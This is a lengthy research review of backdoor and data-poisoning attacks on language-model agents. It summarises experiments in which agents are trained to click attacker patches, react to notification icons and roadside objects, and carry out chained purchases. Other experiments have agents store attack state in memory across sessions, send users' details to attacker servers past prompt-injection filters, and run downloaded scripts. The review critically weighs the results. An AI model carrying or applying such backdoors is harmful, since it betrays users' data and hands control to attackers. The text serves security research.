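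Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B on grounding data that was 10 percent poisoned. On a standard grounding test, the models pointed to the patch in 94 and 95 percent of cases, compared with 3 and 2 percent for clean models. Accuracy on screenshots without the patch hardly changed. The training data contained only web pages and phone screens, but the attack also worked on desktop screens, with success rates of 97 and 98 percent.

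The backdoor still worked after Ye and colleagues trained the grounding models further on clean tasks to make them complete agents. The smaller agent clicked on the patch in 73 to 75 percent of triggered steps on phones and 91 to 94 percent on the web, and the larger agent did so in 86 to 91 percent and 97 to 98 percent. Success depended largely on whether the attack had changed the model's vision component, which processes the image, or its language component, which produces the answer. For the smaller model, success on phones dropped to between 9 and 17 percent if the attack had changed only the language component, but stayed at about 75 percent if it had changed only the vision component.

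In a separate test, GPT-4o did the planning and a backdoored model did the grounding. The attack succeeded 82 to 88 percent of the time on web pages but only 39 to 42 percent on desktop screens, so the earlier desktop result does not hold for all desktop screens. Ye and colleagues suspect the desktop images' high resolution, since a vision model shrinks large images, which distorts the patch. An attacker would have to know roughly what size of image the agent receives.

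A trigger need not be visible in the poisoned training images. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Poison Once, Control Anywhere*, altered training screenshots by amounts too small for people to see. They left all the text unchanged, so a reviewer would find every action correct. They calculated the alterations so that training on these harmless-looking examples would push the model's weights in the same direction as training on an openly malicious example. Three small phone agents trained on such data carried out the payload in up to 94.67 percent of cases when a visible trigger appeared on the screen. To calculate the alterations, the attacker needs the same pre-trained model that the victim later fine-tunes.

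### Phone notifications

*AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) delivers triggers through phone notifications, which an attacker with the right contact details can send without controlling the rest of the screen. The trigger is the icon of a popular messaging or social media app in an otherwise ordinary notification. Each icon makes the agent take a different action, such as clicking at a fixed position, returning to the home screen or declaring the task complete.

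Small icons are difficult triggers because notifications from different apps look mostly the same. Luo and colleagues therefore trained the model in two phases. They first used contrastive learning, which makes a model's internal representations of screenshots more alike if they show the same icon and less alike if they show different ones. They then taught the model which action to take for each icon, and included harmless notifications in this phase so that it would not react to every notification.

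Luo and colleagues attacked two phone agents, OdysseyAgent and SeeClick, both built on the model Qwen-VL-Chat. With three icons and three actions, the average success rate was 90 to 96 percent, depending on the agent and dataset. Ordinary poisoning, without the special training design, reached 37 to 82 percent. They also tried prompt injection on the clean agents by writing the attacker's instructions in the notification's text, which worked in only 1 to 3 percent of cases. A more capable agent might follow written instructions more often, so the gap between the backdoor and prompt injection may not hold for other models.

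With up to nine icons and actions, average success was still between 85 and nearly 100 percent, but the backdoor no longer reliably stayed inactive when its trigger was absent. The false-trigger rate on screens with harmless notifications was between 11 and 25 percent, which Luo and colleagues describe as low. At 11 percent per notification, ten harmless notifications would cause at least one misfire in 69 percent of cases, assuming misfires are independent.

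The false-trigger rate also leaves out unintended activations by ordinary messages, which are a more basic problem. A message from a friend carries the same app icon as one from the attacker, so it should trigger the same action, and this would count as a correct activation in the experiment. On a phone that regularly receives messages from these apps, the agent would keep abandoning its tasks, and its owner would probably replace it.

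All the tests used recorded screenshots and scored one action at a time. Luo and colleagues describe how an attacker could send several notifications in a row to make the agent click, type and return to the home screen, but they did not test this on a working phone. They note that agents take a screenshot every two to three seconds and that notifications stay on the screen for two to five seconds, so an agent could miss a short one. Even before the attack, the agents completed only 0 to 12 percent of whole tasks, which left little normal performance for a backdoor to damage.

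### Objects on the road and in the home

When an agent controls a vehicle or robot, the trigger can be a physical object. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 to make decisions for self-driving cars and household robots. The planted behaviours included accelerating towards an obstacle and placing a knife on a bed.

*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* compares three ways of delivering the trigger. The simplest is a special word in the model's input, which worked nearly 100 percent of the time but requires access to the system while it is running. Placing the trigger in a database from which the system retrieves information worked about as often. The attacker can also change the scene itself, for example by putting a rubbish bin at the roadside. This needs no access to the running system and succeeded in 65 to 90 percent of cases.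 One would expect a scene to be a less reliable trigger than a word because its details vary more. The poisoned data also includes "boundary" scenarios, which presumably teach the model to distinguish the trigger from an ordinary street.

In these experiments the model receives only a written description of the scene, so another component has to detect the bin and include it in the description. If that component leaves the bin out, the attack fails, even though the backdoor in the language model is intact.

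*BEAT* (Zhan, 2026) removed this intermediate step by using agents that look at images directly. The trigger object has to work from different angles and in different light, so the training set shows it in many scenes and positions. A second round of training uses pairs of inputs with and without the object to make the agent better at telling them apart. The attack succeeded up to 80 percent of the time, including with objects in places that the training data did not cover. When poisoned data were scarce, the second round improved activation accuracy by up to 39 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

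As in the phone icon experiments, ordinary fine-tuning was unreliable for subtle or variable visual triggers, and explicitly training the model to tell triggers apart helped. A noise patch worked without this extra training, probably because nothing else on a normal screen looks like it. Attackers seem to need more control over training as visual triggers become more natural.

### From success rates to risk

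These studies show that small models can learn backdoors triggered by what an agent observes, since one working example is enough to prove that a model can learn a given kind of backdoor. The models learned to react to brands, buttons, noise patches, icons and household objects, sometimes from a few dozen training examples.

An attack success rate is only one of the numbers needed to estimate harm. Suppose a share $b$ of deployed agents has a certain backdoor, its trigger appears in a share $e$ of their runs, and the payload follows in a share $s$ of those. The share of all runs that end in the payload is then

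$$b\times e\times s$$

The experiments measure $s$. They set $b$ to 1 by training the backdoor in, and $e$ to 1 by including the trigger in every attack test. A success rate of 78 percent is therefore compatible with any amount of harm in the real world, including none. Matsuoka's scale of evidence reflects this distinction. It places attacks that researchers construct and measure themselves at one level, suspicious behaviour in a released product at another and confirmed incidents at a third, so laboratory results do not amount to an incident, however many there are.

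The value of $s$ may also be different for the most capable models. Most of the models in these experiments had between 2 and 13 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might behave differently. A stronger model might learn a subtle trigger from fewer examples, or it might detect that an action makes no sense for the user's task. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned larger proprietary models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but these are several generations old. Feng and colleagues tested much newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but without changing their weights.

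## Experiments with payloads that span many steps or sessions

In most of the experiments so far, the payload was a single purchase, click or command. An attacker who wants an agent to find a document and send it somewhere needs several actions in the right order, and a small chance of failure at each step adds up. The agent also has to keep track of how far the attack has got. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) demonstrated this kind of tracking in a grid world, with a software agent that could see only its immediate surroundings. The trigger, a coloured patch, was visible for one time step, but the agent kept heading for the attacker's chosen location after it vanished. That agent had to remember the patch, whereas a language model agent can reread the trigger in its context for as long as the run lasts. If it has a persistent memory, it can also save a note for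 the next run.

### A chain of triggers in a shop

In October 2025, Qiu and colleagues trained agents to respond to a chain of three triggers, one for each step of a purchase in WebShop. They assumed an attacker who controls all the training and offers the finished agent to the public.

The first trigger is a rare word that someone has to put in the user's request. The second and third are distinctive words already on the shop's pages, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the shop. To choose them, the attacker picks a goal, in this case buying the most expensive product, works out beforehand which searches and clicks lead to it, and takes words from the pages along that route. Each malicious action then brings up the page that contains the next trigger.

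The agent has three ways of behaving:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\text{malicious action } k & \text{if triggers } 1,\dots,k \text{ have appeared in order}\\ \text{rollback} & \text{if a trigger has appeared but the chain is broken}\\ \text{normal action} & \text{if no trigger has appeared}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and a rollback is a step back towards the user's real task. To teach the agent this behaviour, Qiu and colleagues cut ordinary shopping runs into single steps and mixed them with poisoned examples. In some poisoned examples, the chain was intact and the next malicious action followed. In others, a trigger was missing or out of order, and a rollback followed.

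On a test set of 393 trajectories, AgentLM-7B and AgentEvol-7B, both previously trained in WebShop, took the malicious action essentially every time at all three steps. Llama3.1-8B took it in 99, 98 and 95 percent of cases at the three steps, and Qwen3-8B in 100, 95 and 100 percent. Because these rates are per step, Llama3.1-8B would take all three malicious actions in between 92 and 95 percent of purchases.

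False triggering was close to zero, even when only some of the triggers were present. The highest rate in the main experiment was 4 percent, for AgentLM-7B with only the last trigger present. In a variant of the attack that targeted a product in a certain price range, AgentLM-7B took the last malicious step in 20 percent of cases where it had met the first two triggers but not the third. The average false-trigger rate for that step was only 3 percent because it included six easier cases.

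The return to normal behaviour was also less reliable than the averages suggest. When the first and third triggers were present but the second was missing, Llama3.1-8B never carried out the payload, and it made the intended rollback only 57 percent of the time.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model that reads images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and report near-perfect results. They list 100 percent success at the third step in their summary but 75 percent in their detailed breakdown. The summary figures are identical to those for AgentLM-7B, so they may be a copying error.

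### Does the backdoor make agents more robust?

Qiu and colleagues make the surprising claim that this backdoor improves the agent. They compared each original model with a copy fine-tuned on clean shopping data and a copy with the backdoor. These are the shares of ordinary shopping tasks that each one completed:

| Model | Original | Clean training | Backdoor training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
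| AgentEvol-7B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The gain for AgentLM-7B is too large to come from a lucky choice of tasks. On the same 200 tasks, the backdoored copy completed 28 that the clean copy failed, and failed only 4 that the clean copy completed. But AgentEvol-7B only regained its original performance, and the other two models did worse with the backdoor than with clean training. Comparing the backdoored models only with the originals would hide this, because almost any training on shopping data helps a model with no such training.

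Dai and colleagues found similarly uneven results with their backdoor. WebShop scores, out of 100, rose by 1 to 2 points for three models and fell from 55 to 42 for Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the backdoored models with the originals, not with copies fine-tuned on clean data, so the small gains may not come from the backdoor.

Robustness usually means coping with disturbances, and Qiu and colleagues tested two kinds. In the first, the shop returned a blank page. When this happened in the first round, AgentEvol-7B completed 55 percent of tasks after clean training and 78 percent with the backdoor, which is the best evidence for their claim. AgentLM-7B gained only 2 percentage points from the backdoor in the same test. When the blank page came in the third round, AgentLM-7B completed 7 percent of tasks after clean training and 3 percent with the backdoor.

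In the second test, the shop sometimes returned an unrelated page. The backdoored AgentLM-7B completed 47 percent of the tasks, compared with 39 percent after clean training. However, many runs included no unrelated page. In the runs that did, the backdoored AgentLM-7B completed 1.8 percent of tasks (about one run) and the backdoored AgentEvol-7B completed 8.8 percent (about five runs), while the clean copies completed none. Nearly all of AgentLM-7B's apparent robustness in this test therefore comes from completing more tasks when no unrelated page appears.

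The rollback examples are a likely reason for any real gain, since they teach an agent to back out when a page is not what it expected. A developer could include such examples without adding a backdoor. Testing whether the backdoor itself contributes anything would require training a third copy on harmless rollback examples, with the same total amount of data. Until someone does this, the results support only the conclusion that a backdoored agent can score as well as a clean one or better.

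### An attack that waits between sessions

The chain in the shop has to finish within one run, but some attacks take several because the agent never has everything it needs at once. For example, it may have access to private files in one conversation and to the network in another. *Position* (2025), an essay on the limits of language model agents, explains that a language model has no record of earlier conversations unless someone puts one into its context. An attack that spans several sessions therefore has to store its progress outside the model.

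Dai and colleagues used the agent's own memory for this, and described the attack as a Mealy machine. This is a device with a fixed list of states and a rule for every combination of state and input. The rule gives an output and the next state. A turnstile works this way, since the same push does nothing when it is locked and lets a person through when it is unlocked. In symbols, a state $s$ and an observation $\sigma$ determine the pair

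$$(s,\sigma)\mapsto(\delta(s,\sigma),\ \lambda(s,\sigma))$$

where $\delta$ gives the next state and $\lambda$ gives the action. George Mealy introduced such machines in 1955 as a way of designing circuits.

In the main example, the agent collects information in one session and sends it out in another. It also works on the user's request in every session.

| Session | State in memory at the start | What is new | What the agent does for the attacker |
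|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The trigger is in the user's request | Saves the trigger and the state "collect" |
| 2 | Collect | It has no access to files | Waits |
| 3 | Collect | It can read files | Saves the target information and changes the state to "send" |
| 4 | Send | It has no access to the network | Waits |
| 5 | Send | It can use the network | Sends the information to the attacker |

Each move from one state to the next, including a decision to stay and wait, is a transition. Dai and colleagues wrote separate training examples for each transition. Each example was confined to a single session, so none showed the whole attack. When the agent is in use, the note it leaves in memory after one transition becomes part of the trigger for the next. From the second session onwards, the attacker does nothing and the triggers are all in the agent's surroundings.

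This design spreads a payload over time, whereas *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) spreads one across several agents.

#### Where runs drop out

Dai and colleagues tested four models in an environment built with LangChain, a software library for agents. The table gives the percentage of all triggered runs that were still following the plan after each session, averaged over three rounds of 100 runs.

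| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 | 92.3 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 96.7 | 94.7 |

Waiting was easy for the agent, and most failures came when it was collecting or sending the information. Both steps require it to find something, copy a random string exactly and act in the right order.

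The transitions worked better in isolation than in sequence. Dai and colleagues tested each transition separately by placing the agent in the correct state with the correct information in memory, and each succeeded at least 95 percent of the time. Multiplying those rates predicts complete success in 88 to 97 percent of runs, depending on the model, but the actual range was 72 to 95 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted rate was 96 percent and the actual rate was 83 percent. One possible reason is that in a full run the agent has to rely on its own notes instead of correct information supplied by the researchers. The comparison is not exact, because the full runs used some randomness in choosing words and the isolated tests did not, but it suggests that single-step tests can overstate how well a long attack works.

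Without the initial trigger, the models carried out some recognisable part of the attack in 0 to 7.3 percent of runs and tried to send information in at most 0.7 percent. Ministral-3-14B had the highest rate of partial attacks without the trigger and was also the most successful at the attack.

Three other designs used different kinds of plan. In the first, the agent could collect the information from either files or email, and it completed the plan in 74 to 99 percent of runs. In the second, the agent waited until it had observed three conditions, in any order, over three sessions, and it succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of runs. In the third, the agent checked whether the stored information was still current and collected it again if not. Over seven sessions, the two larger models completed this third plan in about 90 percent of runs, but Qwen2.5-7B completed it in only 26 percent. More than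 half of Qwen2.5-7B's runs failed in the first session, before the agent reached the check.

#### A real agent program, with controlled tools

OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that automatically places a memory file in the context of each new session. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B for it and repeated the main attack, which each model completed in 85 of 100 runs. Partial misfires were more common than in the main experiment, at 10 percent for the 7B model and 3 percent for the 14B model. The researchers used the official version of the program, but its tools returned simulated responses, and optional extensions, background tasks and additional memory features were switched off. The attack can therefore run on widely available software without changing it. The experiment didn't test how well the attack would keep working over months of use, with a memory full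 of other notes.

The first trigger was a random string that the researchers typed into the user's request. They note that it could instead arrive in a web page or tool result, but they did not test this. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can continue an attack from what it observes, but not that it can start one that way. Triggers in search results succeeded less often in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so an attack that starts from a web page might fail in the first session more often than the runs in the table did.

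The attack's reliance on memory is also a weakness. If the agent's owner clears the memory between sessions 3 and 4, the attack loses its state and the information it has collected. The backdoor survives, but the agent must encounter the initial trigger again before the attack can restart.

### When the attacker's replies steer the agent

In the two attacks above, the attacker fixes the whole plan during training. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built Back-Reveal, the backdoor mentioned earlier whose triggers combine ordinary words. It lets the attacker adapt while the agent is in use. The attacker publishes a model for a particular group, such as people who care for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and chooses trigger words that this group tends to use in its questions. Once triggered, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to a server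 the attacker controls, in what appears to be a normal search request.

The server's reply enters the agent's context like any other search result. It answers the user's question, but it also steers the conversation towards details the attacker still lacks. A filter might catch a direct instruction to ask for these details, so the reply only mentions that they are relevant to the problem. It can also include the trigger words, so that the backdoor can activate again on the next turn even if the user no longer uses them.

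Zhang and Pei measured the parts of this attack separately. They ran 1,000 triggered requests for each combination of model, subject and trigger length, and the agent looked up the user's details and prepared the outgoing request 94 to 99 percent of the time. They tested for false triggers with 5,000 general-purpose requests, which is an easier test than a carer's everyday questions would be.

They also measured how often the attacker's reply reached the agent after other software had ranked the search results and screened them for prompt injections. The indirectly worded replies got through 81 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the filter, compared with 27 to 40 percent for replies with an explicit instruction. These filters don't inspect the outgoing request in which the theft happens, because they check only what enters the agent's context.

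Zhang and Pei estimated the leak over several turns by multiplying the success rates for the separate parts, without running whole conversations. They assumed that each successful turn reveals two more items from a profile of ten. They estimate that about 7.8 items would leak in five turns if the user cooperates fully, and they describe this figure as an upper bound. The estimate falls to 2.6 items if each turn has only a 50 percent chance of keeping the user engaged and the trigger in context, and to 0.8 if the chance is 25 percent.

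The figure of 7.8 items also depends on the calculation used. The paper's formula for the expected leak assumes the attack stops after the first failed turn, and with the paper's measured rates it yields only 5 to 6 items for a cooperative user. The figure of 7.8 fits a simpler calculation in which every turn succeeds or fails independently. Neither calculation includes evidence on whether people would answer the agent's questions. Matsuoka's rule that results for the separate parts of an attack don't establish the attack as a whole applies here.

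Back-Reveal can work toward a long-term aim without the model having one, because the server keeps the list of missing details and selects what to ask for next. The agent repeats the same short sequence of look-up and request.

### Separate rules or a goal

It is less obvious what the model has learned when no server is directing it. It may have learned separate rules, each linking a certain state to an action, or it may have learned what the attacker wants and choose actions to achieve it. The difference matters for defence because an agent with separate rules stops when one of its steps becomes impossible, while an agent that pursues a goal may find a way around the obstacle.

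Dai and colleagues obtained the most direct evidence by removing the training for one transition at a time. They replaced the examples for that transition (starting the attack, collecting the information or sending it) with benign ones and left the rest of the training data unchanged. They then tested every transition separately in 100 sessions per model, placing the agent in the right state each time. The table gives the range of success rates across the four models, in percent.

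| Training removed | Starting | Collecting | Sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95–100 | 95–98 | 98–100 |
| Starting | 0 | 95–100 | 100 |
| Collecting | 78–100 | 0 | 98–100 |
| Sending | 89–100 | 94–98 | 0 |

The missing transition failed in all 1,200 sessions across the four models. The two waiting transitions, which are not in the table, were unaffected. An agent without training in collection could still send information that someone else had placed in its memory.

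The models seem to have learned a set of separate rules. If they had learned that the goal was to get information out, one might expect them to try at least occasionally to fill the gap, since they had examples of the steps on either side. If the rules are separate, an attacker also has to train every transition well, because the others won't make up for a bad one.

The transitions were not completely independent, however. When Qwen2.5-7B had no training in collection, its success at starting the attack fell from 95 to 78 percent. Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 100 to 89 percent when it had no training in sending. These drops are larger than chance would normally produce in 100 sessions. They could mean that the transitions share something inside the model, but they could also be accidents of training, because each version of the model came from a single fine-tuning run.

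#### Why the removal experiment does not settle it

The experiment provides more evidence about rules than about goals, partly because each training example taught one transition and nothing rewarded the model for completing the attack. A model could reproduce all the examples perfectly without representing their common purpose. Training a backdoor with rewards for the final outcome might produce different results.

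Removing the examples also removed facts that the agent needed. A model that was not trained on the initial trigger would not recognize the random string, so the string would not prompt it to start stealing information, even if it were strongly inclined to do so. Similarly, the sending examples were presumably the only ones that contained the attacker's address. A model that had never seen the address could not send anything to it, even if it had learned the purpose of the attack.

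Finally, the scoring required the prescribed actions and states, so an agent that found its own way to collect the information but recorded its progress differently would have counted as a failure. A few of the full five-session runs reached the attacker's goal after leaving the plan, but this is weak evidence of improvisation, because even a trivial deviation, such as rewriting the note during a waiting session, counted as leaving it.

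Chain-of-Trigger has the same problem. When its chain breaks, the agent returns to the user's task instead of looking for another route to the expensive product. An agent following a rule would behave this way, but Qiu and colleagues trained the agent to do so, so the result is little evidence of what it would do in situations the training did not cover.

Work on simpler backdoors shows that models can learn both less and more than their examples suggest. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the researchers trained a model to react to one particular reference to a technical standard. They expected it to learn the general pattern of such references, but tests with 42 variations showed that it had learned something narrower. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, produced triggered behaviour that was absent from the training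 data. They trained a model to behave like the good Terminator from the film sequels, and it turned malicious when told that the year was 1984, when the first film came out. It had combined the examples with what it had already learned about the character.

That second result shows that a backdoor can go beyond its training examples. It isn't evidence of a goal, because a model can play a known character without planning towards an outcome. The models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) come closer to having a planted goal, since they were trained to covertly favour a particular person or organisation instead of reacting to a fixed trigger. Whether such a model would carry out a long series of actions on that party's behalf is a separate question.

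#### What a better test would need

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) discuss the related problem of how to tell whether a machine shares a psychological process with people. They argue that an experiment can decide between two explanations only if they predict different results. Observing a backdoored agent complete its payload under familiar conditions cannot show whether it is following separate rules or pursuing a goal, because both would produce that behaviour.

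Psychologists who study animals use a standard test called outcome devaluation to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. As *Predictive representations* (2024) describes it, a rat first learns an action that produces food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the rat eat until it is full, and observes whether it keeps performing the action when no food follows. A rat that continues is acting out of habit rather than for the food. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) adds a second criterion, that goal-directed behaviour also changes when the action no longer leads to the outcome.

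For a backdoored agent, the equivalent would be to make the payload pointless, for example by letting the agent read in an ordinary document that the target information is out of date or that the attacker's address no longer works. An agent with separate rules would send the information anyway, while one that pursues the attacker's goal should stop or look for current information. The test works only if the training data did not cover this situation. The agents in the design by Dai and colleagues that rechecks stored information seem to have this flexibility, but they were trained directly to discard an old record and fetch a new one.

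A second test would remove the agent's usual means of carrying out the payload and provide another. For instance, an agent trained to collect information from files could lose access to them but find the same information in an email. This would require new models, because the existing ones were trained in the main experiment on examples of waiting when they had email but no access to files. The memory note would also have to contain the attacker's address and any other facts the agent needs, and the score would have to depend on whether the information reached the attacker, not on whether the agent took the prescribed steps.

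One positive result would not be enough to show that an agent is goal-directed, because the same agent could look goal-directed in one test and habitual in the next. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but it also picked up a useless key in 17 percent of runs. When two equally short paths were available, it took the one with a key on it 67 percent of the time. To test a backdoored agent, one could put the target information in its memory before the attack starts and see whether it still goes to the file to collect it.

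Alternatively, the agent may just be continuing a pattern in its context. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of agents that drift away from their assigned goals, tested this by replacing the agent's earlier messages and tool calls with random text. The results suggested that imitating earlier behaviour was a main cause of the drift. A similar test could erase the record of earlier malicious steps within a session while leaving the attack's state intact. If the payload then stopped, the agent had been imitating its earlier steps.

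Any such experiment also needs to check whether the model is capable of the task. Schulz and Scheuber propose comparing a trained model with an untrained copy that gets the same information as text, after confirming that the copy can use such descriptions. Researchers could similarly tell a copy without the backdoor what to achieve, in a sandbox with synthetic data, and see whether it finds the alternative route. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters might fail even when told the goal, in which case a backdoored version's failure to improvise would reflect a lack of skill.

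## Experiments that poison training data before the agent is built

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker either trained the agent or wrote poisoned examples straight into its fine-tuning data. Two studies suggest that developers who record their own training data may still be at risk. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data directly, and also through a web page or tool that corrupts the data while the developer is collecting them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from text gathered from the web.

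### Direct poisoning and its threshold

Boisvert and colleagues used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent deals with a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change orders. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on working websites in a sandbox, such as the back office of an online shop. In both, the payload is a tool call that sends the customer's details or the user's goal to the attacker's server. An attack succeeds if the agent makes this call with the attacker's address during a task.

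The researchers used an observation attack on both τ-Bench and WebArena. For τ-Bench, they collected 4,000 training samples from successful runs by a larger model. The trigger was a harmless-looking notice in a tool result. In the poisoned runs, the agent made the malicious call immediately after the notice, then finished the customer's task. For WebArena, they copied some of a set of 45,000 page-action pairs, added a hidden passage of text to each copied page and replaced the action. They kept the originals, so the training data included the same page with and without the trigger.

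On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect on an agent with 7 billion parameters. The agent carried out the payload in 1 percent of tasks when trained on 80 poisoned examples, and in 97 percent when trained on 100 (2.5 percent of the data). On WebArena, 225 poisoned examples (0.5 percent of the data) was the smallest amount that had any effect, and with 454 (1 percent) the attack succeeded 99 percent of the time.

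Success rose much more gradually in the shopping experiments by Yang and colleagues. The jump may have occurred because an agent usually takes its most probable action. Each poisoned example makes the malicious call a little more likely, but this has little effect on the agent's behavior until the call becomes more likely than the normal next step. If so, the model trained on 80 examples was already close to having a working backdoor, although the attack would almost never have succeeded in a test.

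The threshold of 80 to 100 examples does not apply to every model. An agent with 3 billion parameters reached only 47 percent with 200 examples, twice the number that was enough for the 7-billion model. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all reached 99.7 percent with 200 examples. Greater size therefore gave no protection, but because all three results were near 100 percent, the test can't show whether the largest models would have needed fewer examples.

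At a 5 percent poison rate on WebArena, a trigger written in ordinary prose worked 98 percent of the time, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length worked 8 percent of the time. Increasing the poison rate to 25 percent raised the random trigger's success rate to 59 percent, but the agent's success at its normal tasks fell from 22 to 11 percent. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. Natural wording also helps an attacker because it is less likely to attract attention.

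The backdoor also worked outside the setting of the poisoned data. After training on retail tasks with 5 percent of the data poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter model carried out the payload in 82 percent of airline tasks, but the 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 1 percent.

Boisvert and colleagues report that the poisoned agents performed as well as clean ones, but their τ-Bench figures show the poisoned agents doing slightly worse. The clean 7-billion-parameter agent completed 42 percent of its tasks, while versions trained at three different poison rates completed 35 to 39 percent. All three poisoned versions of the 3-billion-parameter agent also did worse than the clean one. Each of these six gaps is small enough to be due to chance, but all are in the same direction. A developer would probably not notice the difference, because without a clean copy for comparison they would see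 only an improvement from 23 percent before fine-tuning.

### Poisoning the environment that produces the data

The runs in a fine-tuning set often come from a stronger model, the teacher. For example, GPT-4 produced most of the runs in AgentInstruct. Anyone who controls part of the teacher's environment can therefore influence what the smaller model, the student, learns.

The attacker plants an instruction in a page or tool result, as in a prompt injection. The teacher model follows the instruction, for example by sending the user's details to an outside server. The harness records the page and the action, and the record goes into the training set. The student model then learns to take the same action when the same text appears in its input. The attacker never needs access to the dataset or to either model.

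On τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled one tool, which appeared to log information for compliance. This produced 200 poisoned samples out of 4,000. The web data was harder to poison because the collection method filters it. Hundreds of Llama-3.1-70B agents with different personalities explored the sites. Every four steps, another copy of the model inferred what goal the agent's actions could have served. A further copy scored how well the run fit that goal, and the developer kept only runs with high scores. Even so, 1,242 poisoned samples ended up in a training set of about 54,000.

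These filters check whether a run is coherent, not whether it is safe. The planted text presented the malicious call as a required step for using the site, so a run that included the call could still look like a sensible way to reach a goal.

After fine-tuning, the student carried out the payload in 100 percent of τ-Bench tasks and 92 percent of WebArena tasks when the planted text appeared again. Its success rate on normal tasks also rose, from 23 to 44 percent on τ-Bench and from under 1 to 16 percent on WebArena.

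### Is this only prompt injection?

The trigger in these tests was the planted text, including its instruction, so the student might have obeyed it even without poisoned training. Boisvert and colleagues checked for this by giving the student the same text before fine-tuning. The student obeyed in 17 percent of τ-Bench tasks and 41 percent of WebArena tasks.

The differences of 83 and 51 percentage points show that training changed how the student responds to the text, so the attack does more than exploit an existing weakness.

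It is less certain how much of the change came from the poison. The student could hardly complete any WebArena task before fine-tuning, and it may sometimes have failed to follow the planted instruction because it couldn't write a valid tool call. Training on clean runs would also have taught it to write such calls, and might have made it more likely to follow the instruction. Comparing it with a student trained only on the same teacher's clean runs would settle this. Better tool use is unlikely to explain the whole increase on τ-Bench, where the student already completed almost a quarter of its tasks before fine-tuning.

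The comparison also doesn't show that a harmless trigger would work by itself. Boisvert and colleagues' formal description of the attack treats the trigger and the injected instruction as separate parts of the page. A student with a backdoor in the usual sense should respond to the trigger without the instruction, but the test included both. In the web version, the planted text ended with the same kind of harmless prose that had served as the trigger in the direct attack, so deleting the instruction would have tested the trigger alone.

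Until someone runs that test, the result is best described as a trained-in weakness to one prompt injection. The attacker still has to show the deployed agent an explicit instruction, so defenders could filter for it. Another useful test would be to reword the instruction. If the student also obeyed the new version, training would have made it more vulnerable to prompt injection in general, and attackers who had no part in the poisoning could exploit this.

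The attack is serious even on this narrower reading, because an attacker who leaves the page online can use it both to corrupt the teacher's runs and to trigger the student's backdoor later.

### An agent trained from scratch on poisoned web text

Research on poisoned pretraining began with chatbots. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was enough for three of four attacks to have measurable effects after the model had become a chatbot. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents in the training data could make any of the models tested, which had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.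 In both studies the payload was text.

Hu and colleagues tested whether such poison can make an agent act. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent with three stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, and so keeps control over what the command does on the user's machine.

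Each of the two triggers had its own set of models. One trigger was a file path that contained an AI company's name and appeared in the user's request. The other was a string of rare characters that appeared in surrounding text, such as a chat message or part of a log.

#### One success in 32 attempts

In the main results, a request counts as a success if the agent produces the payload at least once in 32 attempts, on the grounds that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The table shows both this success rate and the share of single attempts that succeeded. All figures are averages over three training runs, measured after the last stage of training, for the more effective of two types of poison.

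| Parameters | File path, at least once in 32 | File path, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The single-attempt figures are the right ones to compare with most other studies of agent backdoors. With one attempt, the headline rate falls from about 92 percent to 51 percent, and the rate for the rare string falls below 2 percent.

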